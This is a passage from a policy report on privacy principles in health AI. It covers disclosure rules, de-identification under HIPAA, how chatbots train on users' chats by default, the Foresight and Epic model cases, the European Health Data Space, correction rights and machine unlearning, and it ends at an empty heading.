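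The AMA's 72% is not directly comparable with Pew's 16%. Pew asked patients about their own care, as far as they knew. The AMA asked doctors about their practice, so a doctor who used AI for a few patients a month counted as much as one who used it for every patient. The most common use, at 39%, was summarizing medical research and standards of care, which need not involve any patient's data. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis. The surveys therefore cannot show how many patients had doctors who used AI in their care without telling them.

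Pew's 46% is better evidence about notice because it comes directly from the people notice is supposed to inform. In the same survey, 72% said it was extremely or very important for providers to tell them about AI use. About 80% wanted to know if AI analyzed their scans, made a diagnosis or explained their lab results, and 56% wanted to know even if it only scheduled an appointment.

Physicians ranked new rules on disclosure to patients last when the AMA asked how much each of seven regulatory actions would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. This ranking may understate their interest in disclosure, because a doctor could believe that patients deserve to know when AI is used without finding this a reason to adopt it.

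Ashoo (2026) notes in *Disclosure Without Control* that no national rule requires providers to disclose every use of AI in a patient's care. Texas broadly requires disclosure of AI used in health care services or treatment. California requires disclosure for certain AI-written messages to patients, but not if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Ashoo also cites a proposal by Mello and colleagues that the ethical duty to tell a patient should depend on how serious the physical risk is and whether the patient could do anything in response.

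Whether a patient can act on the information is a sensible test for deciding when to interrupt an appointment, but it would not satisfy the 1973 principle, which required an organization to give public notice of a system even if no individual could act on it. A hospital could meet both standards by publishing a list of all its AI tools, including software that works in the background, and telling patients in person about the ones that influence important decisions. Ashoo cites federal data showing that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, for purposes such as spotting patients at risk of sepsis.

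### The federal label for predictive tools

The federal government did create a kind of notice for these background tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic record software. Its HTI-1 rule required makers of certified software that supplied a predictive tool to document that tool for its users. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of such tools, which covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis.

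The documentation, often called a model card, had 31 items, including the tool's developer, funder, purpose, training data, performance and known risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. In some respects the documentation was a better notice than the 1973 version, because it covered performance as well as data. But its readers were hospitals and their staff, and nothing in the list required anyone to give patients a copy.

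On October 26, 2026, ONC finalized HTI-5, which replaces the rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the documentation and risk management requirements end on December 28. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. It eventually removed 14 but kept its plan to abolish the model cards.

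ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the compliance burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards' actual readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and check software. ONC's first argument does not address this point, because a hospital can use a card to rule out a tool tested on patients unlike its own, even if clinicians never open the card during care.

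Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's device review. After December 28, a hospital that wants the same information will have to ask for it in its contract. A large hospital may be able to insist on this, but a small clinic probably has less bargaining power.

### Who reads notices?

Critics have objected for years that people don't read or understand privacy policies, and they have good evidence. Reidenberg and colleagues cite an estimate that reading the policy of every website a person visits would take 244 hours a year. They also cite a 2002 report in which fewer than 1% of Yahoo's visitors read its policy, and a survey in which 75% of people wrongly believed that a site with a privacy policy would not share their data. For these people, a policy's existence was worse than useless because it reassured them that their data would not be shared, when reading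 the policy might have shown them otherwise.

Better-written notices would solve only part of the problem. Susser lists other objections: people often have to accept everything or go without the service, and they can't predict what a company will learn by combining small pieces of data. Privacy also has social benefits, which he thinks individuals should not be able to sign away one by one.

Reidenberg and colleagues asked which wrongs notice could prevent if it worked properly. They collected ten years of federal class actions over online privacy and 116 FTC cases, and found four main complaints: unauthorized disclosure, secret collection, poor security and keeping data too long. An accurate, complete and readable notice with a real choice can prevent unauthorized disclosure and secret collection, because people then know what they are agreeing to. Stating how long the company keeps data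 can help somewhat with the complaint about retention, but people still object if that is longer than the company reasonably needs. Notice cannot improve security or prevent a company from breaking its promises.

In Rocky's case, a clear statement that Amazon's service reads the coaching messages aloud could have turned a hidden disclosure into one that users had accepted. But Georgiou and colleagues found a permanent key to the developer's Amazon account inside the app, and no wording in a policy would make that safe. Reidenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the typology also has a gap, because people do not sue over practices they never discover.

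Susser accepts that consent based on privacy policies has failed, and he wants laws that prohibit harmful practices outright. But he argues that notice is still worth keeping because it can alert people to their rights, such as the right to challenge an automated decision. It also informs regulators and advocacy groups, whose lawyers and engineers can understand a long technical document.

Writing a privacy notice can lead a company to change its practices. Susser cites Peter Swire's finding that when a 1999 law made financial firms send out privacy notices, many of them investigated for the first time how they shared data, and then dropped some practices. Something similar happened on a small scale after Georgiou and colleagues sent their findings to the 25 developers. Within days, Hapday rewrote its policy to name its analytics services and AI providers, and Limbic promised to remove the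 microphone permission. Only three of the 25 had replied by November 19, four days after the researchers wrote to them.

These researchers were the kind of reader Susser has in mind, and the policies gave them something to check the apps against. Their results also show that outsiders cannot assume a notice is accurate. Notice is most useful to them when they can compare it with other evidence, which is often hard to get. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing over a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate after human review was 84%. Public records law made that lawsuit possible, but Susser points out that outsiders have few comparable ways to get information from private companies.

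He suggests that notices could become short and simple, perhaps like food labels, once they no longer have to support informed consent. That would suit a patient choosing an app, but a regulator needs the names of the outside companies, the sources of the training data and the retention periods. A health AI company could reasonably publish a short notice for its users and, for everyone else, a full public account much like the notice the HEW committee proposed.

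## Choice and limits on reuse

A privacy notice may tell a user that a company trains models on what she types. Under the 1973 principle of purpose limitation, the company would also need her consent, unless she had reasonably understood from the start that her data would be used for training. The "choice" principle in the FTC's four-part version is much weaker, because it lets the company start training at once as long as she has some way to object.

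The difference between opt-in and opt-out rules matters most for people who do nothing. Under an opt-in rule, an organization may use data only from people who have agreed. Under an opt-out rule, it may use data from anyone who has not objected, including people who never noticed the question. Often nobody asks the person at all, because an institution such as a review board or a government agency has given permission instead.

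The HEW committee would have accepted an institution's permission only under a statute that served a clearly paramount societal interest. A hospital can therefore follow current American law and still fail the 1973 test.

### Is training a new purpose?

Patients give a hospital information so that it can treat them. A hospital that trains a model on their charts and uses it only on its own wards can argue that this is still part of treatment, though few patients in 2015 would have expected their charts to be used this way. The argument is weaker if a software company trains the model and sells it to other hospitals.

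A trained model also allows reuse without any record changing hands. Suppose a hospital uses patient charts to build a model that predicts kidney failure, and later licenses the model to a life insurer. The insurer never sees the charts, but it profits from the information in them. The 1973 principle covers information, and its wording doesn't settle whether that includes a model trained on it. The committee wanted people to be able to stop an organization from using their information for purposes they had not agreed to, so an assessor should probably treat a new use of the model as a new purpose.

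Corfmat, Martineau and Régis (2025), in *High-reward, high-risk technologies?*, see a conflict between deep learning and the many privacy laws that require an organization to fix its purposes in advance. Deep learning often needs large amounts of data before anyone knows what it will be useful for, or whether the model needs it at all. They expect that legislators who want widespread AI will probably have to revisit or relax such rules.

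This argument conflates uncertainty about which data will be useful with uncertainty about what the data will be used for. A hospital may not know whether a blood pressure reading from nine years ago will help predict kidney failure, but it knows that this is what it wants to predict and can tell patients so. The conflict is more serious for general-purpose models, whose developers cannot list the uses in advance.

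### How hospital records reach a training set

HIPAA gives hospitals several ways to train models on charts without asking patients. The simplest is its allowance for health care operations, which covers a hospital's efforts to improve its own care. The hospital can share records with a contractor for this purpose, and the contractor may combine records from several hospitals to help them compare results. But the contractor may not keep the records to build its own product unless it negotiates a clause that lets it de-identify them first.

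HIPAA offers two methods of de-identification. In the "safe harbor" method, the hospital works through a list of 18 kinds of identifier:

1. It removes details that point directly to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household. These include names, phone numbers, email and IP addresses, Social Security and medical record numbers, device serial numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs.
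2. It removes every part of an address smaller than a state. It can keep the first three digits of the ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.
3. It cuts dates about the patient, such as birth, admission and discharge, down to the year, and puts everyone aged 90 or over into one group.
4. It confirms that it does not actually know of a way to identify someone from what remains.

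The woman with kidney disease has ten years of test results. After these steps a developer could see which year each test belonged to, but not how many weeks separated two of them. A model that has to learn how quickly a patient gets worse needs those intervals, so a developer may prefer the other method, "expert determination":

1. The hospital chooses someone with suitable knowledge and experience of statistical methods for protecting identities.
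2. The expert considers who will receive the data and what other information that recipient could reasonably obtain.
3. The expert has the data altered until the risk that the recipient could identify anyone is "very small". One common technique shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which hides the dates and preserves the intervals.
4. The expert documents the methods and results that justify the conclusion.

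HIPAA gives no number for "very small" and requires no license for the expert, whom the hospital normally pays.

HIPAA does not apply to data de-identified by either method. The hospital can sell the data, and the buyer can use them to train any model. The patient has no right to be told and cannot withdraw, since nobody is supposed to know which record is hers. The 1973 principle might not help her either, because a record that truly passes the expert's test would probably not be identifiable by the HEW committee's standard of reasonable certainty. Her protection under the principle therefore depends largely on whether ten years of detailed results can ever pass that test. A patient whose only objection is that a company profits from her illness has no claim under the principles if nobody can tell that the record is hers.

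Researchers who need identifiable charts can ask a review board to waive the patients' authorization. The board must find that the project poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, with a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as soon as possible, and written assurances against further disclosure. It must also find that the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver or without the identifiable data. The need for a waiver is easy to show for a model trained on 200,000 old charts, because many of the patients will have moved or died.

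If a hospital sends a patient's chart to outside researchers under a waiver of authorization, the disclosure belongs on the list that HIPAA lets her request. The list doesn't have to include disclosures for operations or disclosures of de-identified data.

### What chatbot companies do by default

Companies that offer chatbots to the public don't need any of these routes, because their own terms usually determine what happens to the conversations. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined those terms at six American developers. They collected 28 documents, starting with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and following its links, then opening a new account with each chatbot and checking the sign-up process, chat window and settings. They labeled the relevant passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy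 law, and a second team member reviewed each person's work.

The table includes a change that Anthropic made just before the study appeared.

| Developer | Trains on users' chats by default | Way to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently; a notice in the chatbot mentions improving AI models, but the written policies are silent | None specified |
| Anthropic | Yes, since September 2025; until then only if the user opted in | Yes |
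| Google | Yes | Unclear |
| Meta | Yes | None specified |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |

King and colleagues contradict themselves about Google. They list an opt-out in a summary table but write in the text that Google shared no clear way to opt out. Both descriptions have some basis. At the time, Gemini users could keep future chats out of training by turning off their saved activity, which also meant giving up their chat history. This might count as a choice under the FTC's four-part version of the principles, but it is not a choice about training alone.

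Microsoft was the only developer whose policies described removing names, phone numbers and sensitive personal data from chats before training. This would be hard to do thoroughly in chats about health. Software can find a Social Security number by its format, but a woman who describes her symptoms, her job and her sister's diagnosis over several messages may have identified herself without typing anything that looks like an identifier.

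The companies generally left business customers' data out of training unless those customers opted in. A hospital that buys a chatbot for its staff therefore gets a default that matches the 1973 rule, while a patient using the consumer version at home gets the opposite default. King and colleagues also criticize OpenAI for labeling its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which makes refusing seem selfish.

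These findings are about documents, so they are stated evidence. They show what the companies reserved the right to do, but nobody outside the companies can tell which chats were used to train which model.

The general pattern seems to have lasted into 2026. Jennifer King, interviewed that year for Healthcare Brew's *How safe are chatbots for health data?*, said that training by default was still the norm for consumer chatbots and that the large developers mostly promise not to train on business customers' data. The main change for health data is the arrival of separate health products with stricter terms. OpenAI, for example, promises not to train on ChatGPT Health conversations, but a question about a biopsy in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation can still be used for training unless the user has opted out.

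King also pointed out that AI developers can buy personal data from brokers instead of collecting it through a chatbot. California now requires data brokers to report whether they sell data to companies that develop generative AI, and about 30 of those on the state's 2026 register said that they do.

### Four cases

In each of these cases, an organization used medical records on a large scale to build or test software, and nobody asked each patient for specific consent.

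| Case | Purpose | Data | Form of choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind and the Royal Free, 2015 | Testing an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury | Identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients | The hospital relied on implied consent | The regulator found a breach of the law in 2017 but imposed no fine |
| *Dinerstein v. Google*, 2017 | Training models to predict events such as deaths in hospital | De-identified charts, with dates and doctors' notes | None; the university and Google made a contract | Two courts dismissed the lawsuit |
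| Foresight, 2025 | Predicting future illness, officially for Covid-19 research | De-identified records of about 57 million people | An oversight board approved it; an opt-out covered GP records only | Paused since June 2025 |
| Epic, 2025 | Predicting diagnoses and other medical events | De-identified records of 118 million patients | Hospitals decide whether to contribute | Epic has built the models; the consent question is unresolved |

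**DeepMind and the Royal Free.** The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave the records to Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind to test an app called Streams. The app applied a fixed NHS formula to blood tests, so the case concerns software testing, not model training. The Royal Free argued that the app was part of patients' direct care, for which doctors can assume consent. The National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality, disagreed because the Royal Free had sent the records before any doctor used the app to treat anyone. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, investigated for a year and ruled that the deal had "failed to comply with data protection law", according to The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data*.

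The ICO had the hospital establish a proper legal basis and let it keep using the app. A patient later tried to sue on behalf of all 1.6 million people, but in 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected the claim, partly because their circumstances varied too much for a single case.

DeepMind told The Verge in May 2017 that it would never combine the patient data with "Google products, services or ads". Eighteen months later, it announced that the Streams team would move to Google. Patients had no say in which company handled their records, though the move does not mean that Google misused them.

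Matt Dinerstein, the plaintiff in *Dinerstein v. Google*, was a patient at the University of Chicago's hospital in 2015. The university later gave Google several years of de-identified charts and received a perpetual license to use the models Google trained on them. The charts still contained dates of service, and Dinerstein argued that Google could match them to location data from his phone. Google's contract prohibited it from trying to identify anyone.

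In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the patient could not sue, because he had not alleged that Google had identified him or tried to. The court therefore did not decide whether the university had broken its promises to patients. Patients can rarely find out what a company has tried to do with a dataset, so few could meet the court's standard.

NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes Foresight, a model that works like autocomplete for medical histories. Researchers at two London universities trained it on more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions. The data and the model stayed inside a secure NHS computing environment, and the companies that supplied the computing power could not see either.

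The difficulty was the purpose for which the data had been collected. The data included a collection that the NHS had built from family doctors' (GPs') records during the pandemic. medConfidential (2025), a British campaign group on medical privacy, describes it as the complete coded GP history of everyone in England who had not opted out, collected for Covid-19 purposes only. NHS England had presented Foresight as a way to "transform predictive healthcare", and its researchers wanted to expand it beyond Covid-19. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the doctors' organizations learned only afterwards that the training set included GP data. They asked NHS England to stop processing the data and report itself to the ICO, and NHS England agreed to pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project.

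Several institutions had already approved the arrangement. In the parliamentary answer *NHS*, health minister Merron (2025) listed eight reviews of the underlying data-sharing agreement by an independent advisory group and two by a professional one. The last took place in November 2022. After that, individual projects needed approval only from the research program's own board, where an NHS representative could refuse. None of the listed reviews dealt with Foresight itself.

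Patients could keep only some of their data out of Foresight. England has two opt-outs, one for records leaving a GP's practice and one for confidential data held elsewhere in the health service. According to ZME Science, Foresight excluded GP data from people who had used the first, but opting out did not remove data on their hospital visits or vaccinations. Researchers also could not remove anyone from the model after training it. NHS England regarded de-identification as a safeguard, but its director of data access said he could not be fully certain, with such rich data, that nobody could be "spotted in that dataset".

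In the second half of 2026, NHS England's page still described Foresight as paused. The researchers published a paper on it that August. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says the paper contains no results, because the team had not asked for any to be checked and released before the pause. medConfidential is a fierce critic of the project, but if it is right, the public has no way to judge whether the model was worth the dispute.

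Meanwhile, the government has changed the rule for the pandemic data. Gray's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) explains that since February NHS England has had to share the GP records for other health research, but only for people who have explicitly consented to a particular approved study or who lack the capacity to consent and can lawfully take part. UK Biobank and two other large studies have applied. NHS England acknowledges in its guidance that this is "a new purpose for using data which is already being collected". Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025) reports that doctors' representatives still objected that nobody had asked patients about repurposing the collection. Their objection is weaker than it was for Foresight, because the new rule requires consent. However, volunteers who signed up years ago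 may not have had AI in mind. Foresight could not restart under this rule with 57 million people's records, because almost none of those people have given such consent.

Epic sells electronic record software to many American hospitals and pools de-identified records from those that agree to take part. In 2025 it announced models trained on 115 billion medical events from this pool. The models work much like Foresight but were trained on records from about twice as many people. HIPAA does not require the hospitals to ask patients for permission or let them opt out. King told Healthcare Brew in 2026 that she was looking into Epic's training but had not yet been able to examine how it handled consent.

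Foresight and Epic's models are similar in design and both depend on de-identified data, but British doctors stopped Foresight while Epic's models went ahead. The main reason seems to be that the British doctors had a formal say. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records, and they could point to the stated purpose of the pandemic collection. American patients have no comparable representative once a hospital has de-identified their charts. British patients could lose theirs too, because in March 2026 a health minister, Ahmed (2026), said in *General Practitioners* that the government would move toward national and regional decisions on access to all NHS data for purposes beyond a person's own care.

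### Permits under the European Health Data Space

The European Union has written institutional approval into law. The European Health Data Space, a regulation that entered into force in March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make them available for approved secondary uses. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. A company that wanted to train a model on hospital records would go through the following steps:

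1. It applies to a health data access body, a public authority in a member state, and explains its purpose, the data it needs and its safeguards.
2. The access body checks the purpose against a list in the regulation. Training and testing AI systems is allowed as part of health research. Marketing is prohibited, and so is using the data to set insurance premiums or make job offers.
3. If it approves, it issues a permit for that purpose and those data. The company gets anonymized data unless it can show that it needs pseudonymized records.
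4. The company works inside a secure computing environment and can take out only results that contain no personal data. Whether a trained model counts as such a result is a difficult question, because models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

The access body must also publish information about the permits it grants, so outsiders can see who is using health data and why. This restores some of the public notice HEW wanted.

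Anyone can opt out of these secondary uses at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse that choice later. But the opt-out does not cover data already in use under an earlier permit, and member states may override it for certain important public purposes. The scheme does not meet the 1973 standard of explicit consent, because data can be used unless the person opts out. It comes closer to the committee's exception for uses authorized by statute, since legislators chose the permitted purposes and an authority outside the company applies them.

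Mayrhofer (2025), in *How the world of biobanking is changing with artificial intelligence*, calls the access bodies gatekeepers and possible bottlenecks, and argues that their mandate is still unclear. She also warns that opening public health records to large technology companies could damage the trust that made people willing to share them. How well the regulation protects patients depends heavily on how strictly these bodies assess applications. A purpose such as "improving health care with AI" could cover almost any product, and an access body that accepted it would give patients little protection beyond the secure environment.

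### Would it work to ask everyone?

The main objection to the 1973 rule is that it would require more decisions than people could handle. A patient with ten years of records might get a request from every team that wanted to train a model, each with its own explanation, and would soon agree or refuse without reading. People already treat privacy policies this way. Such consent would satisfy the wording of the principle without giving the patient any real control.

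Asking for consent can also distort the data. When a Canadian stroke registry began asking patients for written consent in 2001, its nurses enrolled 39% of eligible patients in the first phase and 51% in the second. Of the enrolled patients, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the others. Many of the sickest people could not have signed a form, so a model trained on the registry would have greatly underestimated the risk of dying from a stroke. The problem was less severe overall in the 17 studies that Kho and colleagues reviewed for the *BMJ* in 2009, where about two-thirds of some 160,000 patients had agreed to let researchers use their records. Those who agreed often differed from those who did not, but in no consistent direction, which makes the bias hard to correct for.

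Opt-outs remove far fewer people. The sharpest rise in opt-outs in England came in 2021, when the government planned a large new collection of GP records. NHS Digital, which ran the program, later wrote that the collection "quickly ground to a halt" over concerns about transparency and security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reports from a minister's letter that the episode pushed the national opt-out rate above 5%. Losing 5% of records would do little harm to most models, though it could matter for a rare disease or a small community with particular reasons for distrust.

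By comparison, UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people and recruited about 5.5% of them, and its volunteers are healthier and better off than the general population. Its opt-in was demanding, since joining meant giving blood and spending hours at a clinic, so the 5.5% does not measure the same thing as the 95% under an opt-out. Still, the gap shows why researchers care so much about the default. The 95% are not all supporters, because many have probably never heard of the opt-out.

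The reply to these objections is that without consent, the institution that wants the data also decides whether it should have them. If people can refuse, the institution has a reason to explain its plans beforehand. In Foresight's case, the board that approved projects belonged to the research program, and patients found out from a press release. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* complains that the original publicity barely mentioned the Covid-19 restriction and that NHS pages stressed it only after the outcry.

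Institutions that decide alone may also get less data. Stanciuc reports that about 60,000 more people in England opted out over four months in 2026, during a controversy over Palantir, the American company that runs an NHS data platform. That is only about 0.1% of the population, and the minister blamed media attention. But he worried that the government's health plan might fail "if patients stop sharing their data".

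The objections are strongest for old hospital charts, where the patients are hard to find and the missing ones may be the sickest. For those charts, an opt-out that covers every copy, with a decision by someone outside the project, seems a reasonable substitute for individual consent, although it is weaker than the 1973 rule. The objections are much weaker for consumer chatbots, because the company can ask users one clear question before training on their health conversations and has no duty to produce an unbiased picture of who has strokes. King and colleagues also recommend requiring opt-in, but their reasons are that most users never change a default and that the present defaults protect business customers better than the public. Anthropic used opt-in until September 2025 while developing some of the leading models, so a developer could hardly call it impracticable. Anthropic's decision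 to change the default suggests that opt-in was giving it less data than it wanted.

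## Access, correction, deletion and accuracy

Suppose the woman with kidney disease finds that her health assistant keeps wrongly describing her as diabetic. The mistake might be in a hospital record the assistant imported, in a note saved from an old conversation, or in a conclusion the software drew from her prescriptions. It could also come from the model itself. How well the 1973 rights of access and correction work depends on where the mistake is.

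| What she asks about | 1973 principles | HIPAA, if a hospital holds it | GDPR | What is technically possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported medical record | See it, correct it or add her version | See it, ask for an amendment | See it, correct or complete it, sometimes erase it | Everything, with ordinary database software |
| Stored conversation or memory | The same | The same, if staff use it to make decisions about patients | See it, correct it, usually erase it | Everything, but each copy needs separate treatment |
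| Inferences about her | See and contest those on record | The same, if staff use them to make decisions about patients | See and contest them; an explanation of automated decisions | Easy if the company stores them |
| A model's parameters | Unclear, because the model has no separate record of her | Nothing | Depends on whether the model contains personal data | Retraining without her data; quicker methods are unreliable |

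### Imported records

A hospital chart and an assistant's copy of it are both ordinary records with a separate entry for each diagnosis, so someone can correct one entry without changing the others. Correcting every copy is harder. If a patient's hospital chart wrongly says she has diabetes, correcting only the assistant's copy may not help for long, because the next update could import the mistake again.

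Under HIPAA, a hospital that accepts a patient's correction must make reasonable efforts to inform the people the patient names and anyone else it knows might rely on the mistake. But it can refuse to amend an entry that another provider created, unless that provider is no longer available. The GDPR imposes a broader duty to pass corrections on to recipients, and it lets patients have incomplete data completed. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that patients can get a first copy of their medical records free, without giving a reason.

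HIPAA includes no right to deletion, and state laws generally require hospitals to keep charts for years. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for legal duties and health care. The HEW committee also allowed organizations to keep outdated data in archives, as long as nobody could retrieve it for routine use. A consumer health assistant rarely has a comparable reason to keep a user's data after the user asks to delete it.

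### Conversations and memory

If a user typed last year that she had diabetes, the stored conversation accurately records what she typed, even if the statement is wrong. She needs a way to add a correction or delete the conversation so that the assistant stops using the incorrect statement.

Many assistants have a memory feature that picks facts out of conversations, saves them as short notes, and adds the relevant ones to the model's input later. The model's parameters do not change, so deleting the note "has diabetes" removes it from future input. But the note and the conversation are separate records. The note may remain after a user deletes the conversation, and the software may recreate a deleted note if the conversation still exists. A company that answered a user's access request with only transcripts would omit the notes, which are the records most likely to affect the assistant's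 next answer to that user.

Conversations also contain data about other people. If a user mentions her sister's depression, the company holds health data about someone who may never have used the product. The HEW committee would have let people who appear only in someone else's record see their data if its use could affect them. The GDPR gives the sister a right of access whether or not the use could affect her, though the company would have to find her in the transcripts and protect the user's privacy when it replied.

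### Inferences

The assistant may describe the woman as diabetic because her record lists metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors also prescribe for other conditions. The HEW committee's definition of personal data covers both the prescription and any stored conclusion drawn from it.

Other definitions of health data are narrower. Corfmat and colleagues note that a law can define the data by their medical nature, by their medical purpose, or by what they reveal when combined with other data. A guess that someone has diabetes, based on their grocery purchases, might not count as health data under a law limited to data that are medical by nature.

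HIPAA's right of access covers a risk score that doctors consult when choosing treatment, but generally not one that the hospital calculates only to check its own performance.

The GDPR's right of access is broader. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data. An AI system's written assessment of a patient seems comparable. In 2025 the court held that people subject to an automated decision must get an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The HEW committee's standard was similar, so a company that stored its profile of a user as a list of a thousand numbers could not meet it by sending her only the numbers.

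A prediction is harder to correct than a diagnosis. If a model gives a patient a 30% chance of kidney failure within five years and her kidneys are still working after that time, the prediction was not necessarily wrong. But she can challenge the data behind it, such as a test result that belongs to someone else.

### False answers about real people

A trained model has no separate entry to correct, because training spreads the effect of each example over many parameters that also affect answers about other people and subjects. Engineers can adjust parameters to change one answer, but the answer to a related question may still reflect the mistake. For example, a model adjusted to give someone's correct date of birth might still get their age wrong. Companies can instead give the model reliable documents to answer from, or block some of its output.

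Blocking a false answer can also remove accurate information about a person. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI told him that it could not correct the date. It could block the answer only by filtering out everything about him. According to noyb, OpenAI also failed to tell him what data it held on him or where the data came from. noyb filed a complaint in Austria under the GDPR. CPO Magazine reports that a privacy researcher whose ChatGPT-generated biography was full of mistakes filed a similar complaint in Poland in 2023.

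noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes the best-known complaint, which concerns a much worse mistake. A Norwegian user, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself, and it falsely said he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his children. It also included some true details about his life. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports OpenAI's reply that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the online search added since then improves accuracy. Search probably helps less for private individuals, because there may be no reliable page about them to find.

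Regulators have been slow to decide these cases. The Austrian complaint went to Ireland's regulator, and noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in late 2025. The Norwegian complaint is now in Ireland too, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR violations, but Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports that a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. Courts may prove more useful to people harmed by false answers. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* reviews four recent cases from China, Germany and the United States and concludes that courts are increasingly holding AI providers responsible for managing the risk.

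Jansen also argues that an invented statement may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. A false diagnosis in a confident medical summary would presumably count. The 1973 principle fits less well because it lets people correct "a record", and a chatbot's answer may never become one. If a doctor copied the answer into a chart, the patient could dispute it like any other entry.

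### When a model counts as personal data

GDPR rights apply to a model itself only if it contains personal data. In 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how to determine whether a model does. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. Training data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and outsiders can sometimes recover it.

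A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data from the model or that the model could output it in response to a question, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stricter testing than one available only to a hospital's staff. Passing a test against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. If a developer cannot document its claim of anonymity, the regulator can treat that as a violation in itself.

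According to the EDPB, if a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether its later use is also unlawful. The EDPB expects a hospital that buys a model to have checked how the developer obtained the data. But if the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the original violation should not make its later use unlawful. A company could therefore break the law during training and still have a lawful product. Regulators can still punish the original violation and, where lesser measures are not enough, order the company to delete the whole dataset or the model.

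The opinion does not analyze Article 9's special rules for health data, which a medical developer must also satisfy. It suggests some voluntary safeguards. A developer could wait between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object. It could also let people report output that reproduces their data, and try to make the model unlearn that data.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Few laws clearly require it. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* notes that the opt-out in the European Health Data Space covers future uses of data but not models that developers have already trained, partly because tracing and removing one person's contribution is difficult.

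The surest method is to delete the person's records and train a new model from scratch, but this can be very expensive for a large model. In 2019 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper version:

1. The developer divides the training records at random into, say, 20 equal parts, keeping each patient's records together.
2. It trains a separate model on each part.
3. To make a prediction, it combines the predictions of all 20 models, for example by a vote.
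4. When a patient asks for deletion, it removes her records and retrains only the model that had used them.

One deletion therefore takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 20 patients request deletion, the chance that a particular part contains none of their data is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so on average the requests affect about 64% of the parts and the developer must retrain about 13 of the 20 models. With 100 requests, over 99% of the parts are affected, and the developer might as well retrain all the models. Handling the 20 requests one at a time would take as much computation as a full retraining, so the developer has a reason to make patients wait until it has a batch.

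Dividing the data also makes each model weaker. If 100 patients in the whole dataset have a rare disease, each model learns from about five of them. A large chatbot needs far more text than one part would contain, so the method suits small prediction models better.

Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. One of the simplest, gradient ascent, changes the parameters so that the model does worse on the deleted records. Other methods also train the model further on the remaining records to limit the damage to its overall performance.

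Researchers test an approximate method by comparing the model it produces with one retrained without the deleted records. They check whether the first model is still accurate and whether it still shows traces of those records. A common check for traces is a membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to tell from the model's output whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker who is only guessing scores 0.5, and one who gets every record right scores 1.

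### Results on medical data

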